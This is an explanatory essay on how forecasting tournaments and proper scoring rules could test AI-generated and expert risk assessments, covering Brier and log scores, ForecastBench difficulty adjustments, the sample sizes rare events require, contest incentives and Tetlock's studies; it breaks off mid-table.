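# Forecasting tournaments as a test of AI-generated risk assessments against expert judgement

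## Forecasting tournaments and AI risk assessments: the background

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people, teams or machines give probabilities on the same set of questions and are scored once the answers are known. Researchers run these contests to find out whose probabilities deserve trust. An AI risk assessment is a judgement of how much harm an AI system could do and how likely that harm is, usually written by the company that built the system. Language models can now write these assessments too, including numerical estimates, and a tournament is one way to test how accurate those estimates are.

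In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model among others, Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low" (misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend). A hypothetical forecaster might instead give a 3% chance that one of these models will cause more than $1 billion in damage by 31 December 2027. The first claim is a verbal rating, while the second gives a numerical probability for a specific event by a set date, and this difference matters throughout the subject.

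On 1 January 2028 somebody can check whether the damage happened and score the forecaster. A rating of "low" can't be scored because it doesn't specify an event, a date or a probability. If no disaster happens, the rating looks right. If one does, the company can reply that low risks sometimes come true, and it may well be right. The forecaster could say the same about one forecast, but not about a hundred. If she gives a 3% chance to each of a hundred separate events, about three should happen, and if fifteen do, something is wrong with her numbers.

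Words of this kind do carry some information. Anthropic grades its claims from "somewhat unlikely" through "unlikely" to "very unlikely", and gives about sixty pages of argument for its ratings on misalignment alone. It also revises its ratings. Its earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 called the risk of sabotage by the model "very low but not negligible". According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised one of its ratings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, after security incidents that involved its models. Anthropic therefore judged the risk to be higher, but the words alone could describe a rise from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, or from 1% to 5%.

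At present, the main outside check on such ratings is for outside reviewers to read the argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems (those at or near the best capabilities of their time), agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and much other non-public data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviews like these can find flaws in the reasoning, but a reviewer's agreement that risk is low is a second judgement, and there is still no outcome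 to check either judgement against.

### How a tournament works

Most of the work in a forecasting tournament goes into making the questions answerable. For a question about AI risk, organisers could use a threshold from legislation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's Senate Bill 53, which defines catastrophic risks as those that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Organisers might then ask whether a cyberattack in which the attackers used a frontier AI system will cause over $1 billion in damage before 1 January 2028.

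Resolving a forecasting question means giving it an official answer under rules that the organisers fixed in advance. For a question about damage from attacks that use AI, those rules must specify whose damage figure counts, who decides whether the attackers used an AI system, and how much use is enough. Jackson and colleagues raised such problems with a workshop of 22 experts, who pointed out that reported damage varies widely between sources. The common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's part in an attack, even when another source has confirmed it. If the organisers don't settle these rules, participants end up forecasting different things under the same question, and their scores mean very little.

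Each forecasting question has a deadline by which the forecaster must commit and a later date on which it resolves. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define the task as stating the probability of a yes, given only the information available before the deadline. This restriction is easy to arrange with people but not with a language model, because the answer may be in its training data or it may fetch an article from after the deadline. Xu and colleagues call both problems leakage. The cleanest way to avoid leakage is to ask about events that have not happened yet, which means waiting for the results.

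Participants then submit probabilities, and most tournaments let them update. A forecaster who gave 3% in January may raise it to 6% in March after a serious incident, then gradually lower it again as the deadline approaches and nothing further happens. The organisers can score the forecast in place on a fixed day, or score the forecast in place each day and average the scores, which rewards people who were right early.

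Tournament organisers can also combine the forecasts into one and score it as though it came from another participant. When the probabilities are small, the method of combining them can change the conclusion. If three people give 2%, 3% and 10%, the median is 3% and the mean is 5%, so someone who wants to know whether the risk is below 4% would get opposite answers from the two methods.

Last comes the score. The simplest in wide use is the Brier score. For a yes/no question it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

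Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the organisers average them over many questions. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, so a mean above 0.25 is worse than having no opinion. Xu and colleagues class the Brier score as a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes.

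The hypothetical forecaster who said 3% would score 0.0009 if the billion-dollar damage never occurred and about 0.94 if it did. A rival who said 1% would score 0.0001 if it never occurred. Their scores would then differ by only 0.0008, even though one estimate is three times the other, so we can learn almost nothing about who was right from a single question about a rare event.

A good score takes two separate skills. Calibration is the ability to give probabilities that match how often events happen. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

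A forecaster can be perfect at either calibration or discrimination and bad at the other. In a town where it rains one day in five, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster says 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry one. He discriminates perfectly, but his probabilities are badly off. Over a long run, her mean Brier score is 0.16, which is better than his score of about 0.23. Yet his forecasts are more useful, because anyone who spots the pattern can read 60% as "rain" and 50% as "dry".

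A regulator needs discrimination to choose which of two AI models to examine more closely, and needs calibration as well to decide whether a risk falls below a fixed limit. If verbal ratings such as "low" and "moderate" are attached to events with dates, we can test their discrimination by checking whether the "moderate" events happen more often. We cannot test their calibration until somebody says what probability each rating stands for.

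### What an AI risk assessment contains

A developer's risk assessment has to cover five things. It needs a threat scenario that specifies who does what to whom, and by what route. It needs evidence, mostly from tests, of what the model can do. It also needs estimates of how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and how much the safeguards help.

Developers have put most of their measuring effort into capability tests. Jackson and colleagues argue firmly against treating the results as measures of risk, because a test can establish that a capability exists but not how probable or serious any harm from it would be. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software leads to a billion-dollar loss only if somebody wants to attack, gets hold of the model, gets past its safeguards, and picks a target whose defences fail. Each of these steps has its own probability, which a benchmark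 score does not measure.

A risk model links the factors that lead to harm. In the scenario-based method that Jackson and colleagues describe, the analyst estimates how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The analyst uses past data to set a baseline for attacks without AI, then estimates the uplift, which is how much AI help increases each factor.

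In a hypothetical example, there are 200 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI help raises the attempts to 300 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million, of which $25 million is uplift. Together the two increases more than double the damage, though neither looks alarming alone. Safeguards that prevent half of the uplift would leave $12.5 million of it.

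Verbal ratings can't be used in this kind of calculation. Anthropic holds that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models, and that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If the first phrase means 5% and the second means a 60% chance that the safeguards work, the remaining risk is 2%. If they mean 0.1% and 90%, it is 0.01%. Two careful readers could both agree with the text and still differ by a factor of 200 in their estimates of the risk.

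Some steps in a risk assessment are hard to score even when they are expressed as numbers. Forecasters in a tournament could predict how many attacks of some type will occur next year, and those predictions could be scored with decent incident records. Uplift is harder to score because it is the difference between what attackers do with AI and what they would have done without it. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attackers working without AI to become scarce as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, so that only experiments with recruited participants may be able to measure uplift.

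### Who produces the numbers

AI systems can enter this process in two ways. In an AI-assisted assessment, the model may search the literature, draft the scenario or critique the reasoning, but a person weighs that work and decides on the figure. Anthropic, for example, includes in its August report a review by its own model, Claude, of the misalignment assessment. In an AI-generated assessment, the model produces the probabilities itself, for example through simulated experts, which are copies of a language model that answer as different specialists.

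In practice, it is not always clear whether an assessment is the model's or the analyst's. If an analyst accepts every figure the model proposes, the assessment is AI-generated even if it carries the analyst's name. A tournament can address this by entering the model's raw numbers and the analyst's final numbers as separate participants. If their scores are the same, the analyst added nothing that the score can measure. Without a separate entry for the model, a good result for the pair would give little indication of whether the model could do the job alone.

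Superforecasters, domain experts and AI systems could all assess AI risks. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments, though much of their track record is on subjects far from AI. Domain experts, such as virologists or security engineers, have professional knowledge of the subject but may never have had a forecast scored. AI systems are easy to test because they can answer thousands of questions at little cost, and they may have to judge the risks of systems very similar to themselves.

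### Why regulators need an answer

Developers already have to estimate these risks for legal reasons. The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. They may go ahead with a model only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

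The Code leaves the form of a risk estimate open. A signatory may offer a single word such as "moderate", a grid that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a percentage range against a range of damage in euros. Both of the claims at the start, the "low" and the 3%, could therefore be in an acceptable format. The methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", but Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code does not define this term and that the field has no consensus on what it means. A developer could presumably argue that a panel of virologists is the state of the art, or that its own model is. It is hard to see how a regulator could dispute either argument without some record of which method has been accurate.

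Two less conspicuous provisions come closer to requiring such a record. Signatories sort risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give that estimate as a probability distribution and draw on aggregate forecasts. Because the tiers have to be measurable, the estimate can be scored against the date when a model exceeds that tier.

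The other provision requires signatories to add a safety margin before they call a risk acceptable. The margin must allow for the limits of the assessment itself, and the Future of Life Institute's copy gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. There is hardly any such history for catastrophic risks. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, and the events are hopefully rare, so the assessments alone would take decades to build a usable record.

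## How calibration is scored, and how many questions it takes

The length of forecasting record needed depends on the scoring rule and on how rare the events are. Organisers need a rule under which forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs, and enough questions that luck has little effect on the average score.

### Why honest forecasts score best

A scoring rule is strictly proper if any report other than a forecaster's true belief worsens her expected score. Many reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability a forecaster put on what happened. Somebody predicting whether a fair die will land on six should say about 17%. Under this rule, she would average 0.72 points by saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%, and she would do best by saying 0%.

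The Brier score has no such loophole, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and she scores (1 − p)². Otherwise she scores p². Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change q(1 − q), because it depends only on her belief. The term (p − q)² is zero if she reports q and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The same algebra works for accuracy. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that being off from the true probability adds the square of the distance to a forecast's expected penalty.

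This incentive is weak for small risks. A forecaster who believes 3% and says 1% loses 0.0004 points on average, so a developer with a commercial reason to say 1% would hardly notice the penalty.

Scoring rules can easily lose properness by accident. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index", which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight earns 100% and a constant forecast of 50% earns 50%. They first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then corrected the claim after readers objected. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, which is the distance between forecast and outcome. If a forecaster believes the risk is 20% and reports p, her expected absolute error is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is smallest at p = 0. She would therefore do best to report 0%, as would anyone who believes the risk is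 below 50%. The problem shrinks quickly with more questions. Kučinskas and colleagues find that with ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to the honest one.

Early resolution can also distort scores. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as a yes. If the platform averaged scores over just the days before the question resolved, forecasters could gain by predicting nearly 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore averages over every day up to the scheduled close, with a score of zero for the days after an early resolution. Questions about whether an AI disaster will happen by some date have the same structure, so they need the same treatment.

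Brier scores from different decades can be on different scales. Some older tournaments added the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", so their scores run from 0 to 2, and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. For yes/no questions, halving these scores makes them comparable with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

### The logarithmic score and confident errors

The main alternative to the Brier score is also strictly proper:

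log score = ln(probability given to the outcome that happened)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The best possible score is 0, for a forecaster who gave 100% to the right answer, and all other scores are negative. A forecaster who gave 99% to an event scores −0.01 if it happens and −4.6 if it doesn't. At 99.9%, she scores −0.001 or −6.9. The extra confidence raises her score by 0.009 if she is right and lowers it by 2.3 if she is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if she expects to be wrong less than about once in 255 times.

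The Brier and log scores differ most on the forecasts that matter for catastrophic risk. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus cites its interest in consequential tail events as a reason for preferring log scores.

Under the logarithmic score, a single forecast of 0% on something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Metaculus avoids this by restricting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. That is sensible for most questions, but it prevents forecasters from entering a risk of one in ten thousand.

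Proper rules can also rank forecasters differently. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, the true probability is 70%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 51%. The Brier score favours the 51% forecast, while the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, favours the 90% forecast. Forecasters do best under both rules by reporting honestly, so organisers have to choose a rule by deciding which errors they mind most, preferably before they see the results.

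### What a Brier score is made of

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the mean Brier score splits into miscalibration, discrimination and base-rate uncertainty. To calculate them, sort a forecaster's N questions into groups by the probability she gave. In group k, she gave probability pₖ to nₖ questions, and a fraction oₖ of those events happened. Across all N questions the fraction that happened, or base rate, is ō. Then

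Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is miscalibration, the gap between what she said and what happened. The second is discrimination, which measures how much outcomes differed between her groups and improves her score. The last term is the uncertainty in the questions, which is the same for everyone who answers the same set.

If 40 of 100 questions turn out yes, the base-rate uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Forecaster A says 10% on fifty of them, and five of those events happen. She says 70% on the other fifty, and 35 happen. Her miscalibration is zero, and because each group's rate is 0.3 from the base rate, her discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Forecaster B says 40% on all 100. He is also perfectly calibrated, but he doesn't distinguish the likelier events from the less likely ones. Forecaster C sorts the questions into the same two groups as A but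 gives more extreme probabilities, 1% instead of 10% and 90% instead of 70%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.024 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.174 |

C beats B comfortably in spite of his overconfidence. A tournament that reported calibration alone would put B level with A and C last.

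Because of the base-rate term, a forecaster can also get a very low Brier score without being able to tell which events will happen. If disasters of some kind happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who answers 1% to every question scores about 0.0099. That looks far better than A's 0.15, even though she can't tell which disasters are coming. Brier scores from a tournament on rare events therefore can't be compared with scores from one on elections.

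Real results are rarely as neat as A's. Even if 10% is exactly right for each of fifty independent questions, the chance that exactly five happen is only about 18%. Any other count makes the forecaster look miscalibrated when she isn't. For a forecaster like A, who divides her questions equally between correct forecasts of 10% and 70%, this false miscalibration averages 0.30/N over N questions. That is 0.003 on a hundred questions, which is too small to matter, but 0.03 on ten, which is more than C's real overconfidence.

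### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A mean Brier score depends on which events a forecaster chooses, so someone who sticks to safe questions will look more skilled than they are. *An IRT forecasting model* points out this problem and proposes estimating the forecaster's expertise and the event's difficulty together on one scale, using item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests. The large platforms use simpler corrections.

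Metaculus uses the peer score, which is a forecaster's log score on a question minus the average log score of the other participants, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give 80%, 60% and 40% to an event that happens. Their log scores are −0.22, −0.51 and −0.92, so their peer scores are about +49, +6 and −55. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so the difficulty largely cancels out.

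Before the platform existed, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) proposed the same idea in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. They subtracted the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's own score. A forecaster can't change the others' scores by altering her own report, so honest reporting remains her best strategy if her payment is the resulting score itself.

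Peer scores are comparable across questions only if the competition is about equally strong on each. A score of +10 is easier to earn against beginners than against professionals, so a forecaster could raise her total by seeking out questions that only beginners answer. Metaculus gives a zero for any question a participant skips, which treats it as an average performance, and ranks people by the sum of their peer scores. This stops someone from winning with a lucky streak on a few questions.

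With only two competitors, a peer score reduces to 100 times the difference between their log scores. A score of +5 means that one competitor gave the actual outcomes about 5% more probability than the other, on geometric average. Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, where zero means equal performance, to compare a team of AI forecasting bots with a team of professional forecasters. This comparison needs the fewest assumptions because it uses only questions that both teams answered, but it still needs enough of them to give a precise result. In Metaculus' analysis of its spring 2026 tournament, the 95% confidence interval was about 7 points wide on 99 questions, compared with about 17 points on 93 questions in an earlier tournament. The width depends on the number of questions and on how much the score gap varies between them. Halving it takes roughly four times as many questions.

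### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Shared questions are not always available. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tracks how well language models forecast, and new models join long after the human forecasters have finished. This hardly mattered at first, because Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, had every model answer every question and ranked the models by plain Brier score. They filled any missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast on questions from prediction platforms, or with 50% on questions generated from datasets.

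Plain Brier scores became unfair once competitors had answered different sets of questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the replacement, a difficulty-adjusted Brier score that subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty. For questions from prediction platforms, that measure is the Brier score of the market's forecast. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.06 on questions where the market averaged 0.05, and another averages 0.18 where the market averaged 0.20. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster is well ahead on the plain score. After the adjustment, their scores are +0.01 and −0.02, and the second forecaster ranks higher.

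Dataset questions, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, have no market price. For these the institute fits a two-way fixed effects model:

score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + noise

The model estimates all the effects together from everyone's scores. If most forecasters do badly on a question, that is counted in the question effect, while the forecaster effect captures how well each forecaster does consistently across questions.

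Both adjustments assume that a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis posted on a forum, checked this against 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions. When the market's Brier score rose by one point, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a point. Forecasters who happen to get hard questions therefore gain a small advantage. The effect on the best-known comparison is slight. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 resolved market questions, against the market's 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. Dominus estimates that their mix of questions worsened this score by about 0.0006.

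The fixed effects model also relies on a chain of intermediate competitors. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, and Bastani and colleagues call their relative performance "fully extrapolated" through other models. This comparison works only if those other models were equally skilled on both sets of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes much the same complaint. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself concedes the point.

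There is some evidence that the adjustment works. In the institute's simulations, according to Dominus, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. The institute designed both the score and the simulation, so an outside replication would be useful.

Dominus also found that comparing published Brier Index values from different dates can wrongly suggest a loss of skill. The site converts adjusted scores into the index by adding back the average difficulty of the whole question pool. As that pool became harder in 2026, the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

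### How many questions a ranking needs

A few months of ordinary questions may be enough to rank models roughly. Bastani and colleagues wait 50 days before they list a new model on ForecastBench, because they need about that much data for a reliable estimate. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) took models with at least 50 resolved market questions in a round, split the questions at random and ranked the models by Brier score on each half. The reliability of the rankings was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from a developer of forecasting systems. Its figure also covers models that range widely in skill, which makes the good ones easy to separate from the bad, but the top two may still be hard to tell apart.

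Mathematics puts a limit on how far clever contest design can help. Frongillo and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, consider contests that must, with high probability, pick somebody whose expected score is within ε of the best among n competitors. For small ε, any such contest needs a number of events at least proportional to

log(n)/ε²

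The minimum number of questions depends more on how close the competitors are than on how many there are. It only triples when the field grows from ten competitors to a thousand, but it quadruples when the organisers halve the gap they are willing to overlook.

### Rare events need hundreds of questions

Contests between forecasters are usually close when the events are rare. Experts in a study of AI and biological risk put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% without certain AI capabilities, and at 1.5% with them. Suppose two forecasters, Low and High, answer a series of independent questions, and Low says 0.3% and High says 1.5% on every one. Each question stays open for one year and counts as one question-year.

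The calculation starts with even odds on who is right. If an event happens, the odds shift by a factor of five towards High, who gave it five times the probability that Low did. If the year passes without one, the odds shift towards Low by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.2%. Multiplying these factors is the same as adding their logarithms, so odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. Each logarithm is also the difference between the two forecasters' log scores on that question, so the calculation shows how long a log-score contest between them would have to run.

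If 1.5% is the true risk, the average movement towards High per question-year is

0.015 × ln(0.015/0.003) + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.997) ≈ 0.0122

and 3.00/0.0122 gives about 245 question-years. If 0.3% is true, the average movement towards Low is

0.003 × ln(0.003/0.015) + 0.997 × ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 0.00724

and the answer is about 414. It takes longer to vindicate Low because his evidence consists of quiet years, and each of them counts for very little.

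Two forecasters who say 10% and 50% also differ by a factor of five, but separating them at the same odds takes only about six questions if 50% is right and about eight if 10% is. The earlier pair needs many more questions because the events they forecast rarely happen.

The figures of 245 and 414 are also averages, and the result of a real contest could easily differ. If the true risk is 0.3%, there is a 29% chance of no events over 414 question-years, which would leave odds of about 150 to 1 for Low. One event (36%) would leave odds of about 30 to 1, and two (22%) only about 6 to 1. Three or more events would occur about one time in eight, and would leave the evidence roughly even or favouring the wrong forecaster.

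Organisers can do little to shorten the wait. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that scoring forecasts of future events can take months or years even for ordinary questions. With fifty independent questions a year, collecting 245 question-years would take about five years, and collecting 414 would take over eight.

These counts assume that the questions are independent. One new AI capability could cause harm in many countries or industries at once, and fifty questions would then provide closer to five questions' worth of information. Witkowski and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every event is an identical copy of the first and extra questions add no information. By a standard rule of thumb from survey statistics, if the questions come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.9, from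 245 question-years to about 466, or from 414 to nearly 790. Metaculus reduces the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments, which stops one event from deciding the ranking but doesn't add information.

Mistakes in recording the answers also matter at this scale. If organisers wrongly record "yes" for one in every 200 questions whose correct answer is "no", those errors alone produce a rate of 0.5%, which is higher than Low's estimate. Disputes over damage figures and AI's part in an attack could easily cause that many errors.

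### Why prizes for first place reward exaggeration

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but they may have a better chance of outscoring everyone else if they exaggerate. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she considers 20% likely. If she instead says 95% while the other still says 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she considers 80% likely, although her expected Brier score is worse.

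Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who compete with one another and found that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. A contest with a single prize can therefore make people whose private beliefs are well calibrated look overconfident.

Some competitors do behave this way. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a data-science platform, told its staff that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five place. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus tournaments of that time encouraged similar distortions and discouraged people from sharing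 information. They also found that the scoring rule on another platform, Good Judgment Open, was not proper.

Entrants who want to win a tournament are tempted to understate rare risks. Imagine ten independent questions and twenty entrants who all believe that each event has a 3% chance. Nineteen forecast 3% for every event and one forecasts 0.1%. There is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the entrant who forecast 0.1% wins. An AI developer that wanted to advertise a top-ranked risk model would have the same incentive, and its model's understated risks would look like skill.

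One way to reduce the reward for exaggerated forecasts is to spread the prize money among participants. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided each tournament's prize pool in proportion to the square of each participant's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. It describes this as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions. But a participant with twice another's total still gets four times the money, so there is probably still some reward for taking risks when there are few questions. Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed joint scoring rules that give rivals a reason to cooperate, and showed how a decision maker could correct the exaggerated probabilities afterwards.

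Witkowski and colleagues went further and proved that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly best. Their solution is a lottery. Each of the n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organisers raise or lower it according to how her score compares with the average of the others:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

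The score here is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The forecaster in the earlier example believes the probability is 80% and faces a rival at 90%. By her own estimate, she now has a 50.5% chance of winning the prize if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

This lottery encourages honest forecasts, but luck mostly decides who wins. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of a hundred forecasters would win at most one time in fifty. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, it almost surely picks the most accurate forecaster, but a contest on catastrophic risk would have very few. The lotteries also need a score with a worst possible value, which rules out the logarithmic score unless organisers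 cap the forecasts, as Metaculus does.

Organisers of such a contest would probably do better to replace the first prize with payments to every participant based on a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues note that paying everyone this way is rare outside experimental labs, because a single large prize attracts more attention and costs less to administer.

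## The case for ranking forecasters by their record

Organisers can measure who forecasts best if they use a proper scoring rule and ask enough questions. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers argue that people should use forecasters' records to decide whose probabilities to trust, because credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute work on the same principle, which applies to machines as well as people. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes the contests as a way to find out which "individuals, teams, or algorithms" are more accurate on which topics.

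In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) argue that knowledge improves prediction only up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that doctorates and Nobel prizes add very little after that. On this view, a virologist's far greater knowledge of how a virus spreads doesn't by itself make her better than that reader at estimating the probability of an epidemic next year.

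### Tetlock's study of political experts

The evidence starts with a study that Tetlock began in the 1980s and published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He questioned 284 experts, including political scientists, economists, journalists and intelligence analysts. Collins describes the method in a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock then tracked the outcomes over almost twenty years.

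Tetlock and colleagues give about 29,000 predictions for the study, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The larger figure probably counts each of the three outcomes separately.

Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several alternatives. The simplest, which became famous as the dart-throwing chimp, gave every outcome the same one-in-three chance, and the experts barely beat it. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they lost to a rule that predicted more of the same, and lost heavily to statistical models. According to Collins, neither years of experience nor working on their own specialty made much difference. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says the major finding was that the experts were overconfident, because they were right about 70% of the time when they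 were 90% confident.

Experts' style of thinking did affect their accuracy. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. When a result surprised them, they moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, while hedgehogs moved theirs only 19% as far. But the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes', because hedgehogs made extreme errors in different directions and averaging cancelled them. A panel of poor forecasters could therefore still give a decent answer.

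Gardner and Tetlock say that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing, but people often cite the study as proof that experts are worse than chance. Lehrer, introducing an interview with Tetlock, wrote that a chimp would have beaten the vast majority of the professionals. Gardner and Tetlock warn against using the result to justify "populist know-nothingism". Tetlock recalls that the British politician Michael Gove, who said that Britain had had enough of experts, still drew on the book in the Brexit debate. Nothing in the book supports trusting the public instead, given how badly the undergraduates did.

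The study may also understate what experts can do. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for the "chimp", which guessed at random. Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have done much better than chance. He also gave the chimp only three sensible options, so it could never lose points for an absurd forecast, such as an economy growing a millionfold. Tetlock and colleagues add that the experts had little reason to try hard, because the study promised anonymity and had no public winners. Caplan's objection doesn't excuse how the experts did against the more-of-the-same rule, though, because the rule was tested on the same questions.

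### The ACE tournament

In 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a contest that gave people a reason to try. The programme, called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran until 2015. Five university-based teams recruited their own forecasters and competed to produce the most accurate probabilities on the same questions, which the intelligence community chose. Topics included whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, oil prices, and clashes between China and Japan at sea. Most were yes/no questions, some had three to five possible answers, and some were conditional. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average.

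Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best combined forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The project had randomly assigned the volunteers in the control group to work alone without training. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year, so the 40% lead comes from the early years.

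The project ran experiments inside the contest, and these are more informative than the victory. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and different ways of working. Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and some shared news and arguments in teams. Everyone who answered at least 25 questions in a year received the same payment regardless of accuracy, so they had no cash incentive to exaggerate, although there were leader boards.

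Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. The second-year scores below are for questions open for at least a month. ACE used the older Brier scale from 0 to 2, so the scores in the table are half the published ones.

| Way of working | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
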